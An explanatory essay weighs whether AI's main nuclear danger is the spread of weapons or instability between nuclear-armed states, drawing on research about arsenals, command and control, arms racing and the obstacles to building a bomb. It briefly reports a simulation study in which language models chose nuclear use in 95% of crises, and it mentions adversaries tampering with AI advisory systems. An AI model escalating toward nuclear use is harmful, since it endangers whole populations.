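# Whether AI's Main Nuclear Danger Is the Spread of Weapons or Instability Between Nuclear-Armed States

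## How a nuclear catastrophe could happen and where AI enters

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting atomic nuclei, or from splitting some and fusing others. Nine states have such weapons, and no one has used one in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A catastrophe could happen if a state or group that has no nuclear weapon today obtained one and used it, or if one of the nine used what it already has. Artificial intelligence could make either more likely, and people who study the problem disagree about which deserves more worry.

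### Who has nuclear weapons

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Roughly 2,400 of these were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 were available for military use. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) estimates that their combined yield equals more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs.

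| State | First test | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
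| Israel | not known | 0 | 90 | 90 |

These estimates are Kristensen and Korda's, and they count a warhead as "deployed" if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

These figures are uncertain. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that China had about 600 warheads, not 620. The upward trend is more certain. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Even then, it would be only about a quarter the size of the American or the Russian stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026).

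### What it takes to acquire a weapon

A state seeking nuclear weapons needs fissile material, a working device, a way to deliver it, and enough secrecy to finish before someone stops the work.

The first requirement for a nuclear weapon is material that has no substitute, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, so a state has to concentrate that isotope in an enrichment plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to breed it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Both routes take industrial facilities, specialised equipment and, usually, years. A terrorist group would struggle to build these facilities, so concern about terrorism centres on the theft of finished material or a complete weapon.

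Knowledge is less of a barrier. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood, before the first test in July 1945, that they could not stop the bomb from spreading by keeping some essential secret. The physics was already becoming widely known. The engineering, such as machining the fissile core and the explosive components, was hard, but Panda sees no particular reason to think that a determined state would fail at it. Controls have therefore concentrated on nuclear material. Inspectors account for the material in states without nuclear weapons and check that none of it has gone to unknown uses.

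A state usually wants to deliver nuclear weapons by missile or aircraft, so it needs a warhead small and sturdy enough for one to carry. A group planning a single attack might need only a truck or a ship.

A state also has to hide each of these steps. Enrichment plants and reactors need space, power and parts that governments watch, and a state caught building them in secret risks sanctions or bombing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel have tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and to coerce its government into bargaining the programme away, so far without success.

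AI could enter this chain by answering technical questions that would otherwise need an experienced engineer. It could also help with procurement, by keeping track of suppliers and scattered purchases, or with concealment, by making a programme's paperwork and communications look ordinary. In each case, the important factor is uplift, meaning how much more the actor can do with an AI system than with the books, search engines and hired experts it already has. AI also gives uplift to analysts looking for secret programmes. High-resolution satellite images can expose hidden nuclear sites, as American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* points out, and machine learning lets analysts get through far more of those images.

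Warhead design is a special case because AI may mostly help states that already have nuclear weapons. Austin Long of MIT, in another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that AI can speed up design only where there is plenty of data on how real weapons perform. The United States has the most, from its decades of testing, and Russia, Britain and France have some. Long thinks that without such data and the modelling to go with it, AI is unlikely to change how weapons spread. China is the possible exception, since it has the computing resources but a more limited test record.

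### Deterrence and what can upset it

Nuclear-armed states keep their weapons mainly for deterrence, because a rival that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. Deterrence works only if the state could still retaliate after being attacked, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, with one warhead on each, and about 970 warheads on submarines. Because silos do not move, an enemy can target them. An attack on nuclear forces rather than cities is called a counterforce strike. Even a strike that destroyed every silo would leave the submarines at sea, and whoever ordered it would have to expect retaliation from them.

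Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads make counterforce more tempting. Suppose one missile carries ten warheads, and each destroys a silo whose missile carries three. The attacker has used ten warheads to destroy thirty. Real strikes would do worse because some warheads fail or miss, but the side that strikes first would still destroy more warheads than it uses, so a side that expects an attack has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Kristensen and Korda write that Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they need missiles on high alert to prevent this.

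High alert makes launch on warning possible, which means firing in retaliation on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has landed. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed before they can be used, but it leaves little time to decide, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and detection, confirmation and the passing of orders must all happen within that time. China appears to be building the same capability, although it still pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. Its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to a US Defense Department assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite. Ground radars would then have to corroborate the alert before anyone could decide how to respond.

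Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. American University divides it into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Either can fail without the other, crisis stability within hours and arms-race stability over years, but a failure in one tends to weaken the other. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack will build more weapons or put more of them on alert, which gives its rival the same doubt. Missile defense can also start this cycle. A shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a state had left after being hit first, so rivals have reason to respond with more warheads.

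Both kinds of stability were under strain before AI became a serious factor. In January 2025, President Trump announced a large expansion of US missile defence, the "Golden Dome". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House counts both events among the signs that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

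### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack and carry or withhold launch orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A retaliatory launch would pass through five steps (warning, assessment, decision, order and launch), and AI could enter at any of them.

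Warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rising missile, and radars then track it. Russia and the United States rely on two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before they authorise retaliation. Past false alarms have shown the value of this rule. Software already does much of the processing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude.

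So far, officers have done the assessment, judging whether the launch is real and what it means. AI could combine the sensor data with records of earlier launches and intelligence on whether the adversary has raised its readiness. Long, in the Federation of American Scientists essay, thinks the added risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from the semi-automated system in use now. Agahi is more wary, arguing that a system can be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell a threat from a test.

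At the decision step, a US president works from a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines it changing gradually. First the same pages appear on a tablet, then the tablet links to other databases, then it offers information the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally it recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. No step looks drastic compared with the previous one. All of them are decision support, in which AI gathers or ranks information or suggests options while a human decides. The usual worry about such tools is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to miss what it doesn't flag.

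Orders travel to the forces as coded messages by landline and radio, and AI could find working routes after an attack had damaged the network. Popular fear centers on automating the launch itself, which has a partial precedent. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system, Perimetr, which would enable a launch without further action by the leadership once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met. Long argues that Soviet leaders built it because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with the decision. A government in a similar position today might be drawn to AI for the same reasons.

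Nuclear use could also begin without an alarm. A leader who was losing a conventional war might spend days or weeks considering a limited nuclear strike, and launch on warning would play no part. AI would then matter through its use in intelligence, targeting and advice, some of which is already routine. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the first sorting of satellite images, which are the basis of much American targeting, nuclear and conventional.

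### AI inside NC3 and AI around it

It is hard to establish how much AI now operates inside NC3 because every nuclear-armed state keeps the subject secret. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. Kristensen and Korda write that machine learning clearly contributes to many of these systems already, though they assume it is used mainly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. The two accounts may differ mostly over what counts as integration, and neither describes AI as having a role in launch authority.

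AI is far more common in conventional forces than in NC3, and it can affect nuclear decisions from there. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* describes several ways this can happen. Faster conventional operations leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, an opaque recommendation can make a commander more likely to act, and autonomous systems that can find or attack nuclear forces threaten the other side's second-strike capability. For example, a program that tracks submarines for conventional naval operations also tracks the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

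Another route is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats it as a separate category from NC3 and the nuclear balance. Five states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) field missile systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker that hits such a launcher in a conventional war may unintentionally destroy part of a nuclear force, and the victim cannot be sure it was an accident. In May 2025 Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional.

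AI did not cause that episode, but it now helps to choose targets in other wars. Agahi reports that the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which significantly cut the time needed for targeting. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but against a state with dual-capable missiles, the same speed would leave less time to notice that a target was part of a nuclear force.

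The distinction matters for policy because the best-known commitment covers only the final steps, authorising and executing a launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in either step. A president could fully honour that agreement and still decide based on information that AI had largely assembled, perhaps without knowing that it had. This is the danger that concerns Shanahan most.

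### What "main danger" means

In this comparison of the two chains, the main danger is the one to which AI adds the most expected harm, meaning the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. This may not be the largest nuclear danger overall. War between existing nuclear powers could be the greater threat to humanity, but if AI barely changed that threat, its main contribution would lie elsewhere. Similarly, AI could give bomb-builders real help but add little expected harm if a lack of fissile material still stopped nearly all of them.

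AI's contribution to each danger is the net change in risk compared with a world in which the same states and groups lack the AI system in question. Software that removes false alarms reduces the risk from instability between nuclear-armed states, and software that finds a hidden enrichment plant reduces the risk from the spread of weapons. Each reduction counts against whatever AI adds to the same risk.

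Some cases involve both chains. If AI helped a new state build a bomb, and that state later stumbled into nuclear war because its warning systems were poor, the harm would count under acquisition, since the state would have had no bomb without AI. Conversely, American University raises the possibility that states that fall behind in military AI will seek nuclear weapons to compensate. AI would then have contributed to the rise of a new nuclear power by upsetting the military balance, without necessarily helping anyone build a weapon.

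## Three views of AI's main nuclear danger

People who write about AI and nuclear weapons mostly hold one of three views about the main danger. The most widely studied view is that AI could destabilize relations between nuclear-armed states. A smaller group worries more that AI could help other states get nuclear weapons. Others think AI is making human leaders more likely to start a nuclear war, though they reject the idea that AI itself will ever make that decision.

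### Instability between states that have the bomb

The argument that instability is the main danger starts from the fact that some states already have nuclear weapons. Building them takes years of industrial work, and AI can help with only some of it. But a state that already has them can use them within minutes if a few people judge that it should, so AI could cause a nuclear attack by altering their judgment once, at the wrong moment.

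Geist and Lohn (2018) gave an early and influential statement of this view in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017 to look ahead to 2040. Each workshop had between 15 and 19 participants, most of them nuclear specialists or AI researchers. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but not on how or why.

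Geist and Lohn's own answer was largely about perception. Finding and targeting every launcher a rival owns is extremely difficult, and there are technical grounds for thinking that even advanced AI would fail at it. But the rival can't be sure of that, and if it believes the system works, it has the same reasons to build more weapons or fire early as it would if the system did work. Geist and Lohn suspect that a capability that nearly works might be even more dangerous than one that already does, presumably because the rival still has weapons to fire and fears losing the chance to use them.

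AI could upset stability without making a nuclear war winnable, by casting even a little doubt on a state's ability to retaliate at some level of conflict. Geist and Lohn's example is Russia's reaction to American targeting and missile defences. In 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, plans for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself past those defences to the American coast. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon, but Russia probably meant it as a last-ditch means of retaliation.

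Geist and Lohn also considered an AI that advises leaders on escalation but isn't connected to the launchers. It could make a crisis safer by reducing human error, or more dangerous if an adversary corrupted its training data. Some workshop participants, whom they call "Complacents", expected such tasks to be too hard for AI to matter much by 2040. Progress in AI has since weakened their general doubts, but it is harder to dismiss their doubt that anyone can collect the data needed to tell real launchers from decoys, because better software does not by itself supply that data.

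Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, reached a more cautious version of this view after a two-year SIPRI project. They had no doubt that nuclear-armed states would adopt AI, and Boulanin said when SIPRI announced the report that the question was "when, how and by whom". If a dominant power used AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival's deterrent would suffer, but if the weaker state did so, the two might become more equally vulnerable to each other, which would be stabilising. AI could also be destabilising before anyone deployed it, because a state might see a rival's investment in AI, even outside nuclear forces, as a future threat to its ability to retaliate.

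Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. This weakens the instability view less than it might seem, because AI could still substantially raise the probability of a war whose main cause was political.

By 2025 the argument had moved into writing about catastrophic risk from AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of cognitive work. One reason they give is nuclear instability, "an underrepresented catastrophic AI risk". Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and the victim might then threaten force to stop them. AI-based intelligence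 could locate submarines and missiles. AI in military decision-making could leave too little time for a call over a hotline. They argue that a race would make these dangers worse because governments would have less time to calm crises or negotiate limits. In a footnote they concede that AI could also lower the risk if its advice proved more reliable or rational.

In the same year, CNAS proposed judging the risk of each use of AI by the role humans keep, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours offence or defence.

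Two statements from autumn 2026 show the current form of this view. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says AI is already being integrated into these systems without the safeguards needed to manage it, and urges every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new kind of safety review. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems are already dangerous because, in a crisis, they could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

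### Acquisition by states that want it

Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that scholars have neglected the danger of proliferation. They say researchers have written a great deal about AI in command and control, strategic stability and escalation, but relatively little about whether large language models could help a state acquire nuclear weapons. They cite eight works on the more studied topics, including one by Allison.

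This is the reverse of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's complaint, but both can be right because they concern different literatures. Nuclear strategists have mostly studied how AI affects existing arsenals, while AI safety researchers have mostly studied what a model could help a newcomer build. These gaps in the research are not evidence about which danger is bigger.

Allison and Herzog's case starts with the skilled specialists that weapons programmes have needed to design a bomb and hide the work. Much of what these specialists know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing and could not easily write it down. A model trained on scientific literature and technical manuals might stand in for some of that experience. In Allison and Herzog's worst case, frontier models rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. Some states that have held back because building a bomb looked too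 complex might then think it feasible.

A language model can acquire skills relevant to bomb design without any developer intending it. A specialised program tends to appear only if some industry will pay for it, and hardly any industry needs software for designing bombs. Language models, however, are general-purpose, and developers push them to master mathematics, coding and science as a whole because that brings in more revenue. In Allison and Herzog's example, a model built to automate spreadsheets or discover drugs also acquires some latent competence in the geometry of explosives.

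Detection has usually improved after a shock. Governments gave international inspectors broader powers after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme. They got better at combining trade and shipping data after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed. If commercial AI improves steadily and detection improves only in occasional jumps, a state might have a period in which it could hide a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog expect this to affect states that now use a legal civilian programme to keep open the option of building a bomb. Some of them might start building one in secret.

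The spread of weapons is also hard to reverse. A government can withdraw a faulty warning program or take missiles off alert, but other states have rarely managed to take an arsenal away from a country that has one. South Africa is the only state that built nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. If one state got past the inspectors, others could follow, since they would know it was possible. Every new arsenal also complicates deterrence. Geist and Lohn point out that during the Cold War five of the six nuclear-armed states regarded the sixth, the Soviet Union, as their main enemy. Today's nine have several overlapping rivalries, and a tenth would add more.

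States have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, but Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states already have skilled users. They compare these users to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a racing drone is already close to being a weapon, while a language model is several industrial steps away from a bomb. Allison and Herzog accept that material and physics would limit even a superintelligent design aid, and they include such a limit in their model of the contest between concealment and detection.

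### War by human decision

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, gives the fullest statement of the third view. Peter W. Singer, a defence analyst whose books are on many US military reading lists, too complains of neglect. Funders have spent millions of dollars studying whether AI would launch nuclear weapons. In one widely reported study, from King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer thinks such studies describe a situation that no government will create.

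Some of his reasons are technical. An adversary could manipulate the data fed to a launch system, and making AI robust against such manipulation has proved very difficult. There is also no data on fighting nuclear wars for a system to learn from. Other reasons are legal. A provision in the US defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same point in 2024. Singer does not base his argument on either kind of reason, since technology advances and governments can change or ignore laws.

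Singer's argument is political. Leaders trust their own judgment, and he finds it absurd to imagine one handing the most important decision of their life to AI. An elected leader would also have to explain the idea to the public, and only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a nuclear launch. He thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

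Singer also sees no military need for AI in nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI for conventional wars, in which they must find, hit and recheck thousands of moving targets. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret work.

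Perimetr, the Soviet semi-automated launch system, is the best-known possible exception, though accounts of it differ. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes a machine apparently designed to fire Moscow's remaining arsenal by itself. Geist and Lohn believe that Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic version in favor of one that always required a human. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, but it is not clear that this means launch by machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give leaders a reason to automate even if they trusted their own judgment.

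The two precedents concern retaliation after an attack has begun, so Singer's claim is more likely to hold for the decision to start a nuclear war than for the decision to retaliate. Ford, a former US arms-control official, even sees some logic in autonomy once a full-scale nuclear war has begun and the only aim left is to destroy enemy weapons before they launch.

Singer's argument has a larger gap. He argues mainly that leaders would not blindly follow AI advice that contradicted their own judgment, but this does not answer Shanahan's worry about the information leaders use to form that judgment.

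### Racing, miscalculation and speed

Singer asks how AI makes humans more likely to choose war, if it will not make that decision itself. His first answer is arms racing, an old pattern that he thinks AI makes worse. One state invests to gain an edge, its rival feels threatened and does the same, and both end up less secure.

In earlier arms races, a state could be well behind and still be safe. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, yet its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. But leaders seem to think of AI as winner-takes-all, so that being behind means losing all control over events, and they fear that a rival who pulled ahead might stay ahead for good. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that exceeded American expectations, commentators in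 the United States at once called it a "Sputnik moment". No one is sure what winning at AI requires. A state in a battleship race knew it needed more battleships, but a state competing in AI may need the most advanced models or may do better by deploying existing ones widely, so it can't easily tell whether it is ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The scores below show only which outcomes a state prefers. In each pair, the first number is the state's score and the second is its rival's.

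| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, when they could each have scored 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the risks of a race, including nuclear instability, reduce the score for mutual racing to 1. That alone would not stop either state from racing, since a state that holds back while its rival races scores 0. But they argue that a race can be avoided because the states' choices are not independent. A state that races makes its rival more likely to race, while agreements and careful deterrence make the rival less likely to do so.

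*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

A race becomes a nuclear danger most directly if one side expects to lose it and attacks a rival that has nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state which believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have strong incentives for sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. They doubt that AGI would bring such an advantage, since competitors might steal the leading model or stay close enough behind. But as with the tracking of missiles, a state could act on this belief even if it were wrong.

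Singer's own example of China points to a limit on this argument. If China's 600 warheads deter a country with 3,700, they should also deter a country with better AI, unless that AI threatens the warheads themselves. An AI race therefore matters most for nuclear risk where leaders think AI could defeat their deterrent, or where the race leads to a conventional war that escalates.

Singer's second answer is miscalculation. Militaries are learning to deceive each other's AI, and political campaigns already use fabricated images that have misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers. He worries more about overconfidence. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. In fact these technologies favoured the defender, and the result was four years of trench warfare. Singer hears the same belief about AI today. Rivals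 can't count AI capability the way they count ships and warheads, and arms races reward people who exaggerate. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and Singer thinks both errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The third is speed. Hypersonic glide weapons are not much faster than ballistic missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and so get much closer before anyone detects them. Singer estimates that they could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. Leaders short of time tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban crisis came up in its first days, before advisers had time to reject them. Speed is probably the weakest part of his case about AI, because although the weapons use AI-enabled navigation and control, it is unclear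 how much less dangerous they would be without it.

### What remains of the instability case

Singer is arguing against films, headlines and simulations more than against the strategists. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that neither American nor Soviet officials had been inclined to trust computers with launch decisions, partly because they jealously kept that power for themselves. Singer's main reason, given eight years later, is the same. In a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled the weapons. Geist said in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* that AI would be "making war more likely even though the humans are still quote-unquote in control".

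Others hold a similar view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes the danger to interactions among automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from RUSI, a London defence think tank, treats AI's effect on how people think about escalation as more important than any decision by a machine. Ford is most concerned about entanglement in a conventional war between nuclear powers. Leaders in such a war have to win without letting it become nuclear, and an AI trained only to win might recommend striking a command centre that also controls nuclear forces.

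All of these dangers involve states that already have the bomb, so the third view is a version of the instability case without machines that launch on their own. It differs from other versions on what is happening inside nuclear forces. Singer says that militaries are not integrating AI into nuclear decisions and that leaders would not consult it about a strike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says integration into nuclear systems has begun, and Ford thinks AI support for leaders making nuclear decisions is highly likely. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, as with other accounts of AI in NC3, but it still affects priorities. Singer regards rules that keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic and would rather limit hypersonic weapons.

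### Where the views part

How much AI could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons depends on whether anything besides a lack of fissile material does much to stop states from acquiring them now. If scarce expertise and fear of discovery are also major obstacles, AI could matter a good deal, especially for a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

The risk of instability depends largely on whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible, or make a rival believe that it had. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI may help states hide their nuclear forces as much as it helps rivals find them, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. The resulting uncertainty could encourage arms racing, but it could also make a first strike less tempting.

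It is also unsettled whether AI would cause more false alarms or fewer. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation, provided people understand its risks better than they do now.

Escalation raises the same problem after the warning has arrived. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Ford suspects that a US president with a few minutes and a short list of prepared options might choose better with AI support. The opposing fears are that the advice could arrive too fast to question, or that an adversary could have tampered with it.

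People who agree on all of these points could still disagree about the main danger because they weigh outcomes differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A large nuclear war could pass that threshold, but a single bomb in one city could not unless it started a larger conflict. Someone who gives more weight to smaller, likelier disasters, or to the decades a new arsenal may last, has more reason to see acquisition as the main danger.

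## Whether AI removes the obstacles to building a bomb

Far more states could build a nuclear weapon than have built one. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that understand the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have no bomb. A terrorist group, by contrast, might badly want a bomb but has no fissile material and no realistic way to make any. AI matters in either case only if it eases the obstacle that is stopping that state or group.

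### What AI can and cannot ease

Of the obstacles to building a bomb, AI most directly affects the need for knowledge. A language model can find, explain and combine published physics and engineering much faster than a person can. It can also pass on some tacit knowledge, for example by suggesting why a process keeps failing, although someone still needs the practical skill to act on the suggestion. Most details of real warhead designs are classified, so public training text probably doesn't include them.

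A weapons programme also faces industrial obstacles. AI could help with procurement and make plants more efficient by predicting equipment faults, but it can't make up for the lack of an industrial base.

Software cannot produce enriched uranium or plutonium, so AI can affect access to fissile material only indirectly. It might help a state build and run the plants that make the material, or help a group plan to steal some.

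The last obstacle is political, since some governments that could build a bomb have never wanted one enough. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany all explored the idea but went little further, while Brazil and Argentina pursued it only to a limited extent. He thinks the lack of a clear motive was a large part of the reason, and a better design tool would not have given them a motive. Fear of being caught also holds governments back, and AI might weaken that fear.

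### The material bottleneck

The clearest statement that material matters more than knowledge comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that represents leading AI developers. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) concludes that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, the Forum finds it easier to point to specific knowledge that is dangerous in itself. It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do.

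The Forum based this on workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute. Experts in AI and in nuclear security considered whether AI could help people steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site. They left out weapon design because it is hard to study without classified information, and the Forum set aside AI used inside nuclear facilities, including for command and control. The project therefore partly assumed the importance of nuclear material from the start. Nobody at the workshops tested whether an AI model could help with the rest of the work of building a bomb.

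*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) argues that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. The main obstacle is therefore getting the nuclear material. If the necessary knowledge is already available, an AI model that repeats it adds little. The report drew on two virtual meetings, in July and October 2025, and on separate consultations. It came out of the same Forum-funded project, so it doesn't independently confirm the Forum's finding.

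The experts Lackner and Kara consulted thought AI would help a would-be thief mostly before an attack, by drawing conclusions from large amounts of scattered public information. It would help less with the attack itself, since someone would probably still have to get into a guarded building. Some also doubted that this help was new, because software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest AI models.

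For terrorist groups, then, the case for a material bottleneck is strong. It is weaker for states, which may be able to make their own material instead of stealing it. Making it takes knowledge and industry, and AI can improve both. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and reported the range of answers, without seeking a consensus, in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Several specialists were seriously worried that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. AI might make specialist skills more accessible, steer researchers away from dead ends, or help find new methods of enrichment.

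Enrichment has been getting cheaper and easier to hide for decades without AI. A secret plant can be much smaller than a commercial one, because fuelling a large power reactor for a year takes many times as much enrichment work as making one weapon. Even so, the specialists emphasised that creating and maintaining a nuclear weapons programme is difficult. Shaw and colleagues were mainly interested in how commercial technology affects existing nuclear forces and did not set out to measure how much AI helps newcomers.

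*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), also from the VCDNP, is the study closest to that question. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for it. Over a year, the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and held a workshop to discuss the results. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries.

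Bajema and Zarka sum up their nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". Most respondents thought that predictive AI, which learns patterns from specialised data, could help with design work such as simulation if the data was good. They expected less from generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI might also help troubleshoot an enrichment process, but the complexity of the work and the shortage of data would limit how much. Respondents expected modest gains from 3D printing and robotics for ordinary components and were sceptical about the most specialised ones. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

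They also ask why a government would use AI at all. The United States built the first bombs before modern computers existed, and a state trying to avoid failure may prefer methods that have already worked. Using a general chatbot is risky because a user without expertise can't tell a good answer from a plausible mistake. Building a specialised system takes data, computing power and AI engineers, who would have to work closely with nuclear engineers from a very different professional culture. Several experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

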